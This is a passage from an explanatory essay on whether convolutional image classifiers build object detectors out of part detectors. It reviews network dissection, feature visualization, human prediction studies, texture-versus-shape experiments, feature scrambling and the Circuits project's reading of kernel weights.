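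Still, individual neurons match more nameable concepts than random combinations of neurons do. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random weighted combinations of them, using a rotation so that no information was lost. The original layer had detectors for five times as many distinct concepts as the rotated one. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above on the rotated activations and got an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without rotation. The network therefore doesn't need neurons that match concepts to classify well, but training produces some anyway.

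### Whether neurons detect named parts

The composition claim depends on part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested for them directly in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They used an AlexNet further trained to locate objects, and photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. After merging some parts and removing very small ones, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object.

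They treated each local peak in a neuron's activations as a detection, with the activation as its confidence. A receptive field in layer 5 covers most of an object, so a peak shows only roughly where the part is. To locate the part more precisely, they fitted a regression for each neuron and part that predicted the part's box from a peak and the activations around it. They counted a detection as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the part's true box. This is much stricter than network dissection's threshold of 0.04, although the two numbers measure different things. They also searched for groups of neurons that worked better together than any single one.

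The test favoured the network in other ways too. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used images from its training set and showed it only crops of the kind of object the part belongs to, so a neuron for cow heads was never tested on dog heads.

They scored detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a part as detected if the best group of layer 5 neurons scored above 30. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts had a detector. When they ignored false alarms and required only that a group detect more than half of the examples, the number rose to 71. So for many parts, some neurons respond to the part but also to much else.

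Single neurons detected some parts much better than others. The best layer 5 neuron for each part scored 58.2 for a person's head, 57.1 for a bicycle wheel, 4.3 for a cat's eye and 1.6 for a person's foot. Across all parts, the best single neurons averaged 19.0 and the best groups averaged 24.2. Scores tended to be higher for larger parts, with a correlation of 0.7. Wheels and heads scored well despite being fairly small, probably because they are so useful for recognising the objects they belong to.

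Not every part has an outline in the collection, so two annotators also looked at the ten images of each kind of object that most strongly activated each layer 5 neuron. They named a part if at least seven of the ten images highlighted it. By this test, only 7% of the neurons on average responded to a part of a given object, and most had no identifiable pattern. But 59 of the 105 outlined parts had a neuron that detected them, compared with 34 in the earlier test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to looking only at the ten strongest images, and suggest that earlier work overestimated the number of part detectors for the same reason.

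The same neuron can also highlight different parts on different objects. One highlighted wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, so anyone who looked only at its car images would have called it a wheel detector. It may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, or these parts may share a property that people don't notice.

The evidence for part detectors was stronger among the neurons that most affected object scores. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time, only about 9 of the 256 had a clear effect on the score for a given object, and 40% of those responded to a part. So a small set of part detectors may account for much of the layer's effect on object scores, even though most of its neurons have no clear label.

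### What a feature visualization can reveal

Dissection and photographs can both leave it unclear what a neuron needs, because things occur together. A dog's eyes, for example, usually appear with a dog's face. Feature visualization is supposed to solve this by optimizing an image from scratch, typically starting from random noise. It works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change, each moving slightly in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. If an eye alone is enough to activate the neuron, the optimized image doesn't need a face around it.

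Without further constraints, the result tends to look like noise. Researchers therefore add a penalty for unnatural images:

```
x* = the image x that maximizes  a(x) − λ · R(x)
```

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, usually averaged over all positions, R(x) measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ sets the weight given to R(x). The final image therefore depends on both the neuron and the researcher's choice of R.

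Feature visualization has a second limitation, which would remain even with a perfect optimizer. The image that maximizes a neuron's output does not determine how the neuron responds to other images. Take the vertical-edge kernel from the first section and let pixel values run from 0 to 255. Its largest possible output is 3 × 255 = 765, for a black left column and a white right one. A second neuron with the same kernel and a bias of −700 has a largest output of 65, for the same image, so the two neurons have the same feature visualization. On the earlier edge patch, with brightnesses of 10 and 90, the first neuron outputs 240 and the second outputs 0. The first responds even to fairly faint edges, while the second responds only to nearly black against nearly white. A neuron might also respond to something quite different at 70% of its maximum, and the optimized image need not contain any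 trace of it. Researchers can even build networks whose visualizations are deliberately misleading, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines how unreliable the method is.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's behaviour

If a picture explains a neuron, a person who has seen the picture should be able to predict what the neuron will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with neurons from many layers of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that activated a neuron very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the references were feature visualizations. With ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Without references, their accuracy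 was close to chance (50%).

Experts did no better than lay people. Participants were only slightly more accurate on neurons that researchers had picked as especially clear than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. Accuracy fell to 65% for visualizations and 73% for photographs when participants saw one reference image instead of nine.

The 92% is encouraging for the content claim, because it means that the images that activate a neuron most strongly usually share something people can see. However, Borowski and colleagues deliberately took the new photographs from the extremes of the neuron's range, to give participants the best chance. Participants had to tell images that activated the neuron strongly from images that barely did, which is often possible by matching colour or texture, without knowing whether the neuron responds to a dog, its head or its fur.

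Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this finer knowledge in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, one with a square patch where it lowered the activation most and the other with the patch where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the neuron more. Someone who knew that the neuron responded to the dog's head would choose the copy with the head uncovered.

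Participants without any reference images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the main object mattered. Feature visualizations raised this to about 67%, as did photographs, including ones with everything blurred except the most important patch, even though these almost show the answer. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored in the same range.

An improvement of seven percentage points is small, which weakens the case for visualization in particular, since its main claimed advantage was that it isolates causes. The neurons may still respond to things we can name. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons at random, and the difficulty varied a lot with the neuron and the photograph. Newer and larger networks don't seem to be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested the idea that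 larger models might have clearer neurons because they have more neurons to spare, and found no practically relevant differences between any of the models it compared.

### Two names for the same pixels

Raters and dissection sometimes gave the same neuron different names. In the scene-trained AlexNet, raters called one neuron in layer 4 a "windows" detector, while dissection matched it with the texture "chequered". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this kind of ambiguity is a problem of principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

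1. The methods identify a concept through examples, such as the image regions that activate a neuron.
2. Dissection compares those regions with a fixed list of concepts. If the right concept is not on the list, the best match will be wrong. Philosophers know this as the "bad lot" argument, after Bas van Fraassen: the best of the available explanations may still be false.
3. Letting people inspect the regions gets rid of the list, but any one region fits several descriptions. Where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is a version of what W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference.
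4. The examples therefore don't settle which concept the neuron stands for, and the labels are unreliable.

Bau and colleagues had already acknowledged the second point, that a neuron matching a concept missing from their collection gets a low score. The third is harder to avoid because it applies to any finite set of images, however large. Feature visualization does not avoid it either, since someone still has to say what the picture shows.

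Still, some labels can be better than others. "Plane" and "shiny tube with bars" predict the same responses to most photographs of airports, but different responses to a matt wooden glider or a chrome pipe with a grille. Räz proposes two ways to narrow the options. The first is to combine methods that have different weaknesses, since these are unlikely to agree by accident. This helps less with dissection, top photographs and feature visualization, which share a weakness because they all depend on a neuron's strongest activations. The second is to use synthetic images in which the experimenter has labelled the intermediate concepts as well as the classes. Such images can include cases that photographs rarely contain, and researchers had already used drawn curves to test the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

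The ambiguity that matters most for the standard account is between an object and a texture that usually comes with it. A dog detector and a detector for fur are active on the same pixels in most photographs, so dissection could call both of them "dog". It takes unusual images to tell them apart:

| Image | Dog detector | Fur detector |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | Active | Active |
| Fur rug | Inactive | Active |
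| Smooth bronze statue of a dog | Active | Inactive |

Zeiler and Fergus describe a real example of the same confusion, a neuron that turned out to respond to grass in the background. If the upstream neuron in a link detects fur, the link is from a texture to an object. Calling that neuron a "dog head" neuron would make the same weights look like evidence that the network builds dogs out of parts.

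Showing that a network relies on a neuron doesn't show what the neuron detects. In the scene-trained VGG-16, the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues switched off the four neurons most important for "ski resort", which dissection had matched with snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where 50% is chance. The drop shows that the network relies on those four neurons, but if the "snow" neuron actually responds to any large white area, switching it off would have reduced accuracy by the same amount.

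## What composition means, and whether classifiers use the arrangement of parts

Even if both neurons in a link have correct labels, the composition claim may be false. It also says that the later neuron detects the whole because it combines detectors of the parts, and "combines" can mean three things, each stronger than the one before:

- *Dependence*: a change in the earlier neurons' activations changes the later neuron's activation.
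- *Conjunction*: the later neuron responds only when several earlier neurons are active together.
- *Arrangement*: the later neuron responds only when the earlier neurons are active in the right places relative to each other.

Dependence is nearly free, since almost any nonzero weight produces it. Conjunction is a matter of the bias as well as the weights. Take a neuron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and give both a weight of 1:

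| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output with bias −1 | Output with bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With a bias of −1, the neuron computes AND, because it activates only when both inputs are active. With a bias of 0, it computes OR, because either input is enough to activate it, although both together produce a larger output. The weights are the same in both cases, so a positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron doesn't show whether the car neuron requires wheels or whether wheels are just one of several features that can activate it.

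Real activations can also exceed 1. If one input reaches 2, the AND neuron outputs 1 even when the other input is 0. The corner detector in the first section has the same fault. Whether a neuron computes a conjunction therefore depends on how large its inputs usually are, and many neurons will fall somewhere between AND and OR.

Arrangement depends on where the weights lie within the kernels. Here is a made-up neuron that detects a dog's face from an eye neuron and a snout neuron, again with activations of 0 or 1:

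```
eye kernel      snout kernel
1   0   1       0   0   0
0   0   0       0   0   0
0   0   0       0   1   0          bias −2
```

When the input has an eye in each upper corner and a snout at the bottom centre, the output is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If one eye moves down a row, the output falls to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the whole face turns upside down, no part lines up with its weight and the output is again 0.

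Unlike this structured detector, a jumble detector ignores how the parts are arranged. For example, max pooling might reduce the activations of an eye neuron, a fur neuron and a snout neuron to one number each, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the region and 0 otherwise. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each number and a bias of −2 then responds only when all three features are present, wherever they are. It therefore responds equally to a dog's face and to the same face cut up and shuffled.

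In ordinary photographs the two detectors would nearly always agree, since dogs' eyes and snouts are rarely out of place. Network dissection would label both "dog head". Their difference matters for the composition claim because a head is an arrangement of parts, and only the structured detector uses that arrangement. Researchers have described a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 in which the parts' positions matter, but that evidence comes from the network's weights, and the next section covers it. Another approach is to give classifiers images with parts missing or misplaced.

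### Humphreys on composition and emergence

The philosopher Paul Humphreys connects composition to emergence in the Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*. He calls a phenomenon conceptually emergent when understanding it requires a new way of representing it. Convolutional networks seem to be a good candidate because each layer depends on the one before it but has a new kind of representation, which one can treat as standing on its own.

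Humphreys compares a layer's activations to a sinogram, the raw data from a medical CT scanner. Few people can read a sinogram, but a mathematical operation called the inverse Radon transform turns it into an ordinary picture of the body. In his view, Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet does the same for a layer's activations. He argues that once its pictures let us see that each layer's content is composed of the previous layer's content, the impression that something has emerged goes away. He contrasts this with merely stating that one level depends on another, which leaves the connection between them "mysterious and unexplained".

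This is a good contrast, and it is the same as the one between dependence and the two stronger conditions. But the deconvnet doesn't provide enough evidence for the argument. Its pictures of a texture in one layer and a dog's face in the next fit equally well with a detector that responds to parts in a particular arrangement and one that responds to the same parts in any arrangement.

Humphreys considers it an open question whether the readable pictures are an artifact of the transformation that produces them. The worry is reasonable because the deconvnet takes its switches from a particular photograph. Räz's argument that any set of pictures fits several descriptions gives another reason for doubt. The vision scientists Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, likewise conclude that neither feature visualizations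 nor heatmaps of important pixels yet explain well enough what functions these networks have learned.

In replies to a reader, Humphreys also questions whether parts of images combine as systematically as words do. Covering a small part of an object can make a classifier fail suddenly, whereas people recognise partly hidden objects easily. He thinks this might mean that composition is less stable in images than in language, but adds that a failure of composition would not be enough to show emergence.

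He also finds it unsurprising that the features of labelled-image classifiers line up with human concepts, since people chose the labels. He would be more interested in a network trained without labels whose features were compositional and had a stable interpretation but matched no existing words. Something like the composition claim would hold for such a network, but the content claim would not, at least as far as existing names go.

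### A task whose rules are known

With photographs, nobody knows the rules by which parts make up objects, or whether exact rules exist. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, got around this by inventing the data. Their random hierarchy model generates strings of symbols from a set of composition rules, so the experimenter knows exactly what a network has to learn. This is a small made-up instance:

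```
class A → p q  or  r p          p → x y  or  z z
class B → q p  or  p r          q → y x  or  x z
                                r → z x  or  y y
```

The symbols x, y and z represent edges, while p, q and r represent eyes or snouts. An example of class A starts from one of the class's two pairs, such as p q. Each symbol is then replaced by one of its own pairs, such as z z for p and y x for q, which gives the input z z y x. Replacing z z with x y leaves the class unchanged, because both stand for p. Cagnetta and colleagues call such interchangeable groups synonyms. Swapping the two halves of the original input gives y x z z, which stands for q p and belongs to class B. A detector that ignored the order of p, q and r could not distinguish these classes.

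In general there are n_c classes and L levels of rules. Each class or symbol has m synonymous groups of s lower-level symbols, drawn at random, except that no group may stand for two different symbols. An input has d = s^L symbols, and the number of possible inputs is

```
P_max = n_c · m^( (d − 1)/(s − 1) )
```

This comes to 2 × 2³ = 16 in the small instance and grows enormously with the size of the input. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks on larger instances and found the number of training examples at which the test error fell to a tenth of that of random guessing. It was close to

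```
P* ≈ n_c · m^L
```

With eight classes, eight synonyms per symbol, three levels and groups of two, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, but the formula gives a P* of only 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to P_max. Depth alone was not sufficient, because even deep networks whose architecture matched the hierarchy needed exponentially many examples when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a regime where the features barely change.

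The formula follows from an argument about statistics. A given pair of input symbols at a given position is more common in some classes than in others, and synonyms share the same class frequencies. Training can therefore group synonyms by their frequencies without any information about the rules. For pairs that are not synonyms, the frequencies typically differ by a relative amount of about (m^L / mv)^(−1/2), where v is the number of symbols at each level. On average, P / (n_c·m·v) of the P training examples combine a given pair with a given class, so the relative error in estimating the frequency is about the inverse square root of that number. The differences become detectable when the error is as small as they are:

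```
P / (n_c · m · v) = m^L / (m · v)      so      P = n_c · m^L
```

To check that networks rely on these correlations to learn, Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task that kept the hierarchy but made each group of symbols equally common in every class. Deep convolutional networks performed little better than guessing, particularly with more than two symbols per level, even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. So a network can learn the hierarchy only if the low-level features carry some information about the class by themselves. If the same holds for photographs, training can combine eyes into a head only if eyes alone carry some information about whether the image shows a dog. Unfortunately, a jumble detector also works well under this condition.

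To find out what the trained networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in an input and measured how much a layer's activations changed:

```
            average of | f(x) − f(x with synonyms swapped) |²
S     =     ─────────────────────────────────────────────────
                  average of | f(x) − f(y) |²
```

Here f gives the layer's activations, and x and y are two unrelated inputs. A value near 0 means that the activations depend on which higher-level symbol is present and not on how it is written. The activations were invariant to swaps at the lowest level from the second layer onwards, to swaps one level up from the third layer onwards, and so on. The layers thus matched the levels of the hierarchy, as the standard account would predict. However, invariance at all levels appeared at the same training set size, so the networks did not learn the hierarchy from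 the bottom up.

This is the clearest demonstration that convolutional networks can learn composition that depends on arrangement. However, it concerns whole layers and doesn't show whether any single neuron stands for p or q. In the model, parts also never overlap, shift or hide one another, and no cue like fur or grass could reveal the class without composition. Cagnetta and colleagues also apply the formula to the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimate about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. Because they chose the assumed values as reasonable ones and the resulting range is wide, the agreement is only weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

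### Whether classifiers need several parts at once

Researchers can test real classifiers for conjunction by hiding parts of a photograph. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li divided images into a grid, typically 7 by 7 squares, and blanked or blurred all but a few squares. They searched for the smallest sets of visible squares that kept the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its value for the full image. An image can have several such sets. They then removed squares from each set one at a time until the confidence fell below half its original value, and counted how many of the reduced sets kept the confidence above various thresholds.

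A classifier that needed every square in a set, like a logical AND, would lose confidence steeply when the first square was removed, while one that added up evidence would lose it gradually, and many reduced sets would still support the classification. Older convolutional networks tended to be confident from a few squares, and any of several different sets was enough. For a photograph of a harvester, some small sets even produced more confidence than the whole image. Most transformers used more squares at once and lost confidence gradually, as did ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers.

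Jiang and colleagues call the older networks "disjunctive" and the others "compositional", which is confusing here. They use "compositional" to mean something like a graded sum in which the classifier needs no particular part, which is almost the opposite of a conjunction. They use "disjunctive" to mean an OR over several small conjunctions. The rules in the random hierarchy model also have this form, for example when class A is p q or r p. Their finding that older convolutional networks are less compositional in this sense is therefore not evidence against the composition claim. It isn't evidence that classifiers use arrangement either, because the visible squares always stayed in their original places.

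Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that how disjunctive a network was depended mainly on the kind of normalization it used, and less on whether it used convolution or attention. Batch normalization, standard in ResNets, rescales each neuron's activations using their average and spread over a batch of training images. Layer normalization, common in transformers, uses the average and spread within a single image. Networks with batch normalization were clearly more disjunctive. The size of the receptive fields had a smaller effect, and transformers that had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network also became more disjunctive.

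Using convolutions therefore does not by itself make a classifier need several parts at once. The original AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1 predate batch normalization, so findings about this need in ResNets may not apply to them.

### Silhouettes with their parts moved

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses arrangement is to keep an object's parts and move them. Baker, Lu and colleagues (*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, 2018) started with six black silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They rearranged the parts of each so that most of the local edges survived but the overall outline did not. In a second version, they kept the overall outline but made its edge saw-toothed, which destroyed the local curves.

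| Silhouettes | Correct label in VGG-19's top five | People correct after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | Under 30% |
| Saw-toothed edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The 97% comes from other intact silhouettes that the participants saw in the same session. VGG-19 failed on only one rearranged silhouette, the shirt, for which its top five guesses included "sweatshirt". For the saw-toothed silhouettes, the correct label ranked 96th on average, and the top guesses often included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, probably because a jagged outline looks like curly fur. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have access to local pieces of contour but not to an object's global shape.

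This is roughly how a jumble detector would behave, but the test used only six silhouettes, and the top-five score hides part of the effect. VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for the intact silhouettes as for the rearranged ones, whereas a pure jumble detector should give it the same probability for both. Some of that difference may come from edges damaged by the rearrangement, so the experiment can't show how much of it is due to arrangement.

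In another of their experiments, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) later summarised this in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* as the networks classifying by texture, which is a stronger claim than the numbers support. The shape label was among the network's top five for seven of the 20 artefacts but only one of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because many artefacts have a distinctive piece of contour, like the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in overall proportions.

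The 2023 paper also describes an earlier test in which AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 were trained to tell squares from circles. The networks classified a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curved pieces, and a circle as a square if it was made of small corners. This shows that they had learned to use local curvature, but that cue is enough to separate plain squares from plain circles, and nothing in the training discouraged it. The test does not show what a network would learn if local pieces were not enough. Baker and colleagues had similarly warned in 2018 that shape information might be present in a network but overshadowed by other cues.

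They suspect a deeper limitation, however. A convolution computes a weighted sum of particular values at particular places, while a square is defined by how its sides relate to each other, whatever they are made of. To test relations more directly, they retrained only AlexNet's last layer to classify pairs of outlines as same or different. The retrained network was right on 54.4% of held-out images, where chance is 50%. ImageNet training had apparently produced hardly any features for comparing two shapes. But this task is harder than anything the composition claim requires, since a dog-face detector only has to find particular parts in particular places, not compare arbitrary shapes.

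### Texture, shape and pieces of shape

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term "texture bias" for the tendency of convolutional networks to rely on texture more than shape. Their cue-conflict experiment used neural style transfer, which applies the surface patterns of one image to another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second. People tended to name the class that matched the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to choose the one that matched the texture. If a classifier's "dog" score depends mostly on fur, there is little need for its late neurons to combine heads and legs into whole dogs.

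*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes both the method and the conclusion. The "texture" in these images also carries colour and pieces of contour, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat painted with chair patterns may be responding to parts of a chair. The algorithm also paints texture over the background, so the texture class covers far more of the image than the shape class. The participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

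The objection about the background has some independent support. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, cite an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which the texture bias was much smaller once the background was removed.

More fundamentally, Burgert and colleagues argue that a forced choice between two cues shows which is more conspicuous, not which one the network depends on. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the whole object but leaves large pieces intact. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up those pieces too. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping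 edges sharp. The images came from 16 everyday categories, and 20 people did the same task. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that the networks and the people retained.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
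| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but a better training recipe raised the accuracy retained after the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%, so convolution alone cannot explain the weakness. In the same tests, networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

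The comparison between shape and texture is less secure, because the two manipulations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy to the shuffle only because the shuffle removes more. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges at the borders of the squares. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with great confidence, so they probably contain more redundant cues than average.

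The dispute over texture matters less to the composition claim than it seems, because a network that relies on local contours, such as those of claws and wheel rims, in any order ignores the arrangement of parts just as one that relies on fur does. Burgert and colleagues' results agree with Baker's on this point. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when large pieces of the object changed places, so it mostly did not need them in order. Shuffling smaller pieces reduced accuracy much more, which suggests that the arrangement within a large piece matters.

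### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Some networks also cannot use large-scale arrangement because of how they are built. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built such networks in 2019 and called them BagNets. Each neuron in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field covering only a small patch of the image, and the network adds up the evidence from all patches regardless of where they are. It can therefore use the arrangement of parts only within a patch. According to Farahat and colleagues, networks of this kind can perform about as well on ImageNet as ordinary ones.

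Classifying ImageNet images therefore requires little information about the large-scale arrangement of parts. An ordinary ResNet may still use it, because two networks can get similar scores in different ways. To test this, Farahat and colleagues scrambled activations inside the network rather than cutting up images, since cutting a photograph damages the parts as well as their arrangement.

They first trained a base network with small receptive fields, between 11 and 95 pixels wide, and froze its weights. They then trained a follow-up network on the base network's last-layer activations, with kernels wide enough to combine features from across the whole image. In one condition, the activations kept their original positions. In another, a random permutation, the same for every image, rearranged them, so every feature was still present but had the wrong neighbours. To control for the added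 depth, they trained another follow-up network that processed only one position at a time.

The experiment used ImageNet, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and human-drawn sketches of 125 kinds of object, which have contours but no surface texture. With the features in place, the follow-up network improved accuracy a lot on sketches and a little on the two sets of photographs. With the features scrambled, the gain disappeared for photographs and shrank for sketches. The control network gained little on any of the three datasets. So the improvement came from combining features in their proper arrangement, which a jumble detector could not have done.

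Farahat and colleagues also scrambled the features of the trained networks at test time. Accuracy fell steeply on sketches, slightly on animals, and by an intermediate amount on ImageNet. It fell much less when they exchanged features only between neighbouring positions, so scrambling alone does not explain the drop.

The effect of scrambling varies widely between ImageNet classes, which the averages don't show. For the base network with 11-pixel receptive fields, Farahat and colleagues compared each class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, before and after scrambling. Some classes kept 91% of their score and others only 5%. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most. All 50 classes in the separate animal collection kept between 61% and 96%.

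Farahat and colleagues think this variation explains why earlier studies disagreed, since each used its own selection of objects. If they are right, whether the same network uses the arrangement of parts would differ between zebras and locomotives. The composition claim would also have to be judged separately for each class, because showing that it holds for cars is little evidence that it holds for coral.

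They also measured how small a piece of an image the network could still classify correctly. Starting from the full image, they repeatedly cropped to 75% of the width and height from each corner, enlarged the result, and continued with every crop that the network still classified correctly. The network with the largest receptive fields, 227 pixels, often needed a smaller piece than the one with 11-pixel receptive fields. A tiny feature such as a short stripe occurs on many objects, so a network that has only tiny features must combine many of them, whereas a zebra's face is specific enough to identify the class on its own. Adding a follow-up network also reduced the size of the piece needed, but only if the features had been in their proper places during its training, apparently because it used their arrangement to build larger and more specific detectors.

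This counters the strongest reading of Baker and colleagues' conclusion, that convolutional networks detect local pieces but not how they fit together. The disagreement is partly about scale. The claw of a hammer counts as one local piece in Baker and colleagues' silhouettes, but for a network whose receptive fields are 11 pixels wide, it is an arrangement of smaller pieces.

The two groups agree about global shape, which Farahat and colleagues found no sign that their networks captured. Even on sketches, they saw little improvement from widening the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 pixels square, which is only 4 or 5% of the image. Baker and colleagues attribute such limits to the nature of convolution, whereas Farahat and colleagues propose that medium-sized features are the most useful for classification. Very small features occur in too many classes, while a complete outline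 changes with every pose and is missing from many members of its own class. The large differences between Farahat and colleagues' datasets favour their explanation, as does the effect of the training recipe in Burgert and colleagues' tests, but neither changing the dataset nor changing the recipe has produced a network that uses global shape.

The 47 pixels also fit reasonably well with Burgert and colleagues' shuffles, in which pieces 75 pixels wide were mostly sufficient and pieces 37 pixels wide were not, though the agreement is only rough because the networks and images differ. If it holds, the composition claim is more plausible for some links than for others. In a typical photograph of a dog, the eyes and snout are often close enough together for a neuron to use their arrangement. The head, legs and tail are usually too far apart for that, and a late "dog" neuron with strong positive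 weights from detectors for all three might respond just as well if they were in the wrong places. These experiments can't show whether any particular neuron does so, because they measure the network's final answer, and a class score can depend on both structured detectors and jumble detectors.

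## Reading links from the weights: curves, dog heads and cars

The kernels give more direct evidence about single neurons than class scores do, and anyone with the trained network can inspect them. In this section, a *link* is a weight, or a whole kernel of weights, from an earlier (upstream) neuron to a later (downstream) one.

The most thorough attempt to find composition in the weights is the Circuits project, a series of articles that researchers mainly at OpenAI published in Distill in 2020 and 2021. In the first article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims: features are the basic units of a network, the weights between features form *circuits* that people can understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them, and the ones they studied often have fewer than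 a dozen features.

"Zoom In" calls its claims speculative and notes that one of the three founding claims of cell theory turned out to be badly wrong. Distill describes the Circuits series, which includes the paper, as early-stage exploratory research. The series' examples have nevertheless become the main evidence that a convolutional classifier combines features for parts into features for whole objects.

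### How to read a kernel

*Visualizing Weights* (2021), one of the later articles, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. Compiled instructions are hard to follow because they no longer include the variable names, so the project used each neuron's feature visualization as its name. Once two neurons in neighbouring layers have names, the kernel between them can be read as a small picture of where the first neuron excites the second and where it inhibits it. A neuron can have hundreds of inputs, so the researchers usually drew only those with the largest kernels, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

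One of the simplest circuits belongs to the neuron in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 that detects the absence of colour. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect particular colours, so any one of those colours is enough to suppress it. It computes roughly NOT (red OR blue OR ...). The circuit is easy to understand but doesn't combine parts into a whole, so a readable link isn't necessarily an example of composition as the standard account describes it.

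InceptionV1 has a complication, which is that many of its neurons don't read the layer below directly. A 1 by 1 convolution first compresses that layer into a small number of intermediate neurons, called a bottleneck, and a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution then reads the bottleneck. To get a kernel between two neurons that have names, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together:

```
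W_ij(d) = Σ_k  u_ik · v_kj(d)
```

Here u_ik is the weight from upstream neuron i to bottleneck neuron k, v_kj(d) is the weight from k to downstream neuron j at relative position d, and the sum runs over all bottleneck neurons. W_ij(d) is the *effective weight*. Only v depends on d, because u comes from a 1 by 1 kernel, which covers a single position.

Suppose the bottleneck has two neurons, and an upstream neuron connects to them with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At one position, they connect to the downstream neuron with weights of 2 and 1, giving an effective weight of (0.5 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) = 0.8. At another position, those weights are −1 and 1, giving (0.5 × −1) + (−0.2 × 1) = −0.7. The upstream neuron therefore excites the downstream one at the first position and inhibits it at the second. Repeating the calculation for all 25 positions of a 5 by 5 convolution produces the complete kernel.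 The calculation ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

The bottleneck also limits what the effective weights can be. In the example, every kernel leading to the downstream neuron is a blend of the same two patterns, however many upstream neurons there are. Training can't adjust each effective weight separately, so some of them may be by-products of the compression. This may be one reason circuits contain so many small, unexplained weights.

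### How curve detectors build on earlier curves

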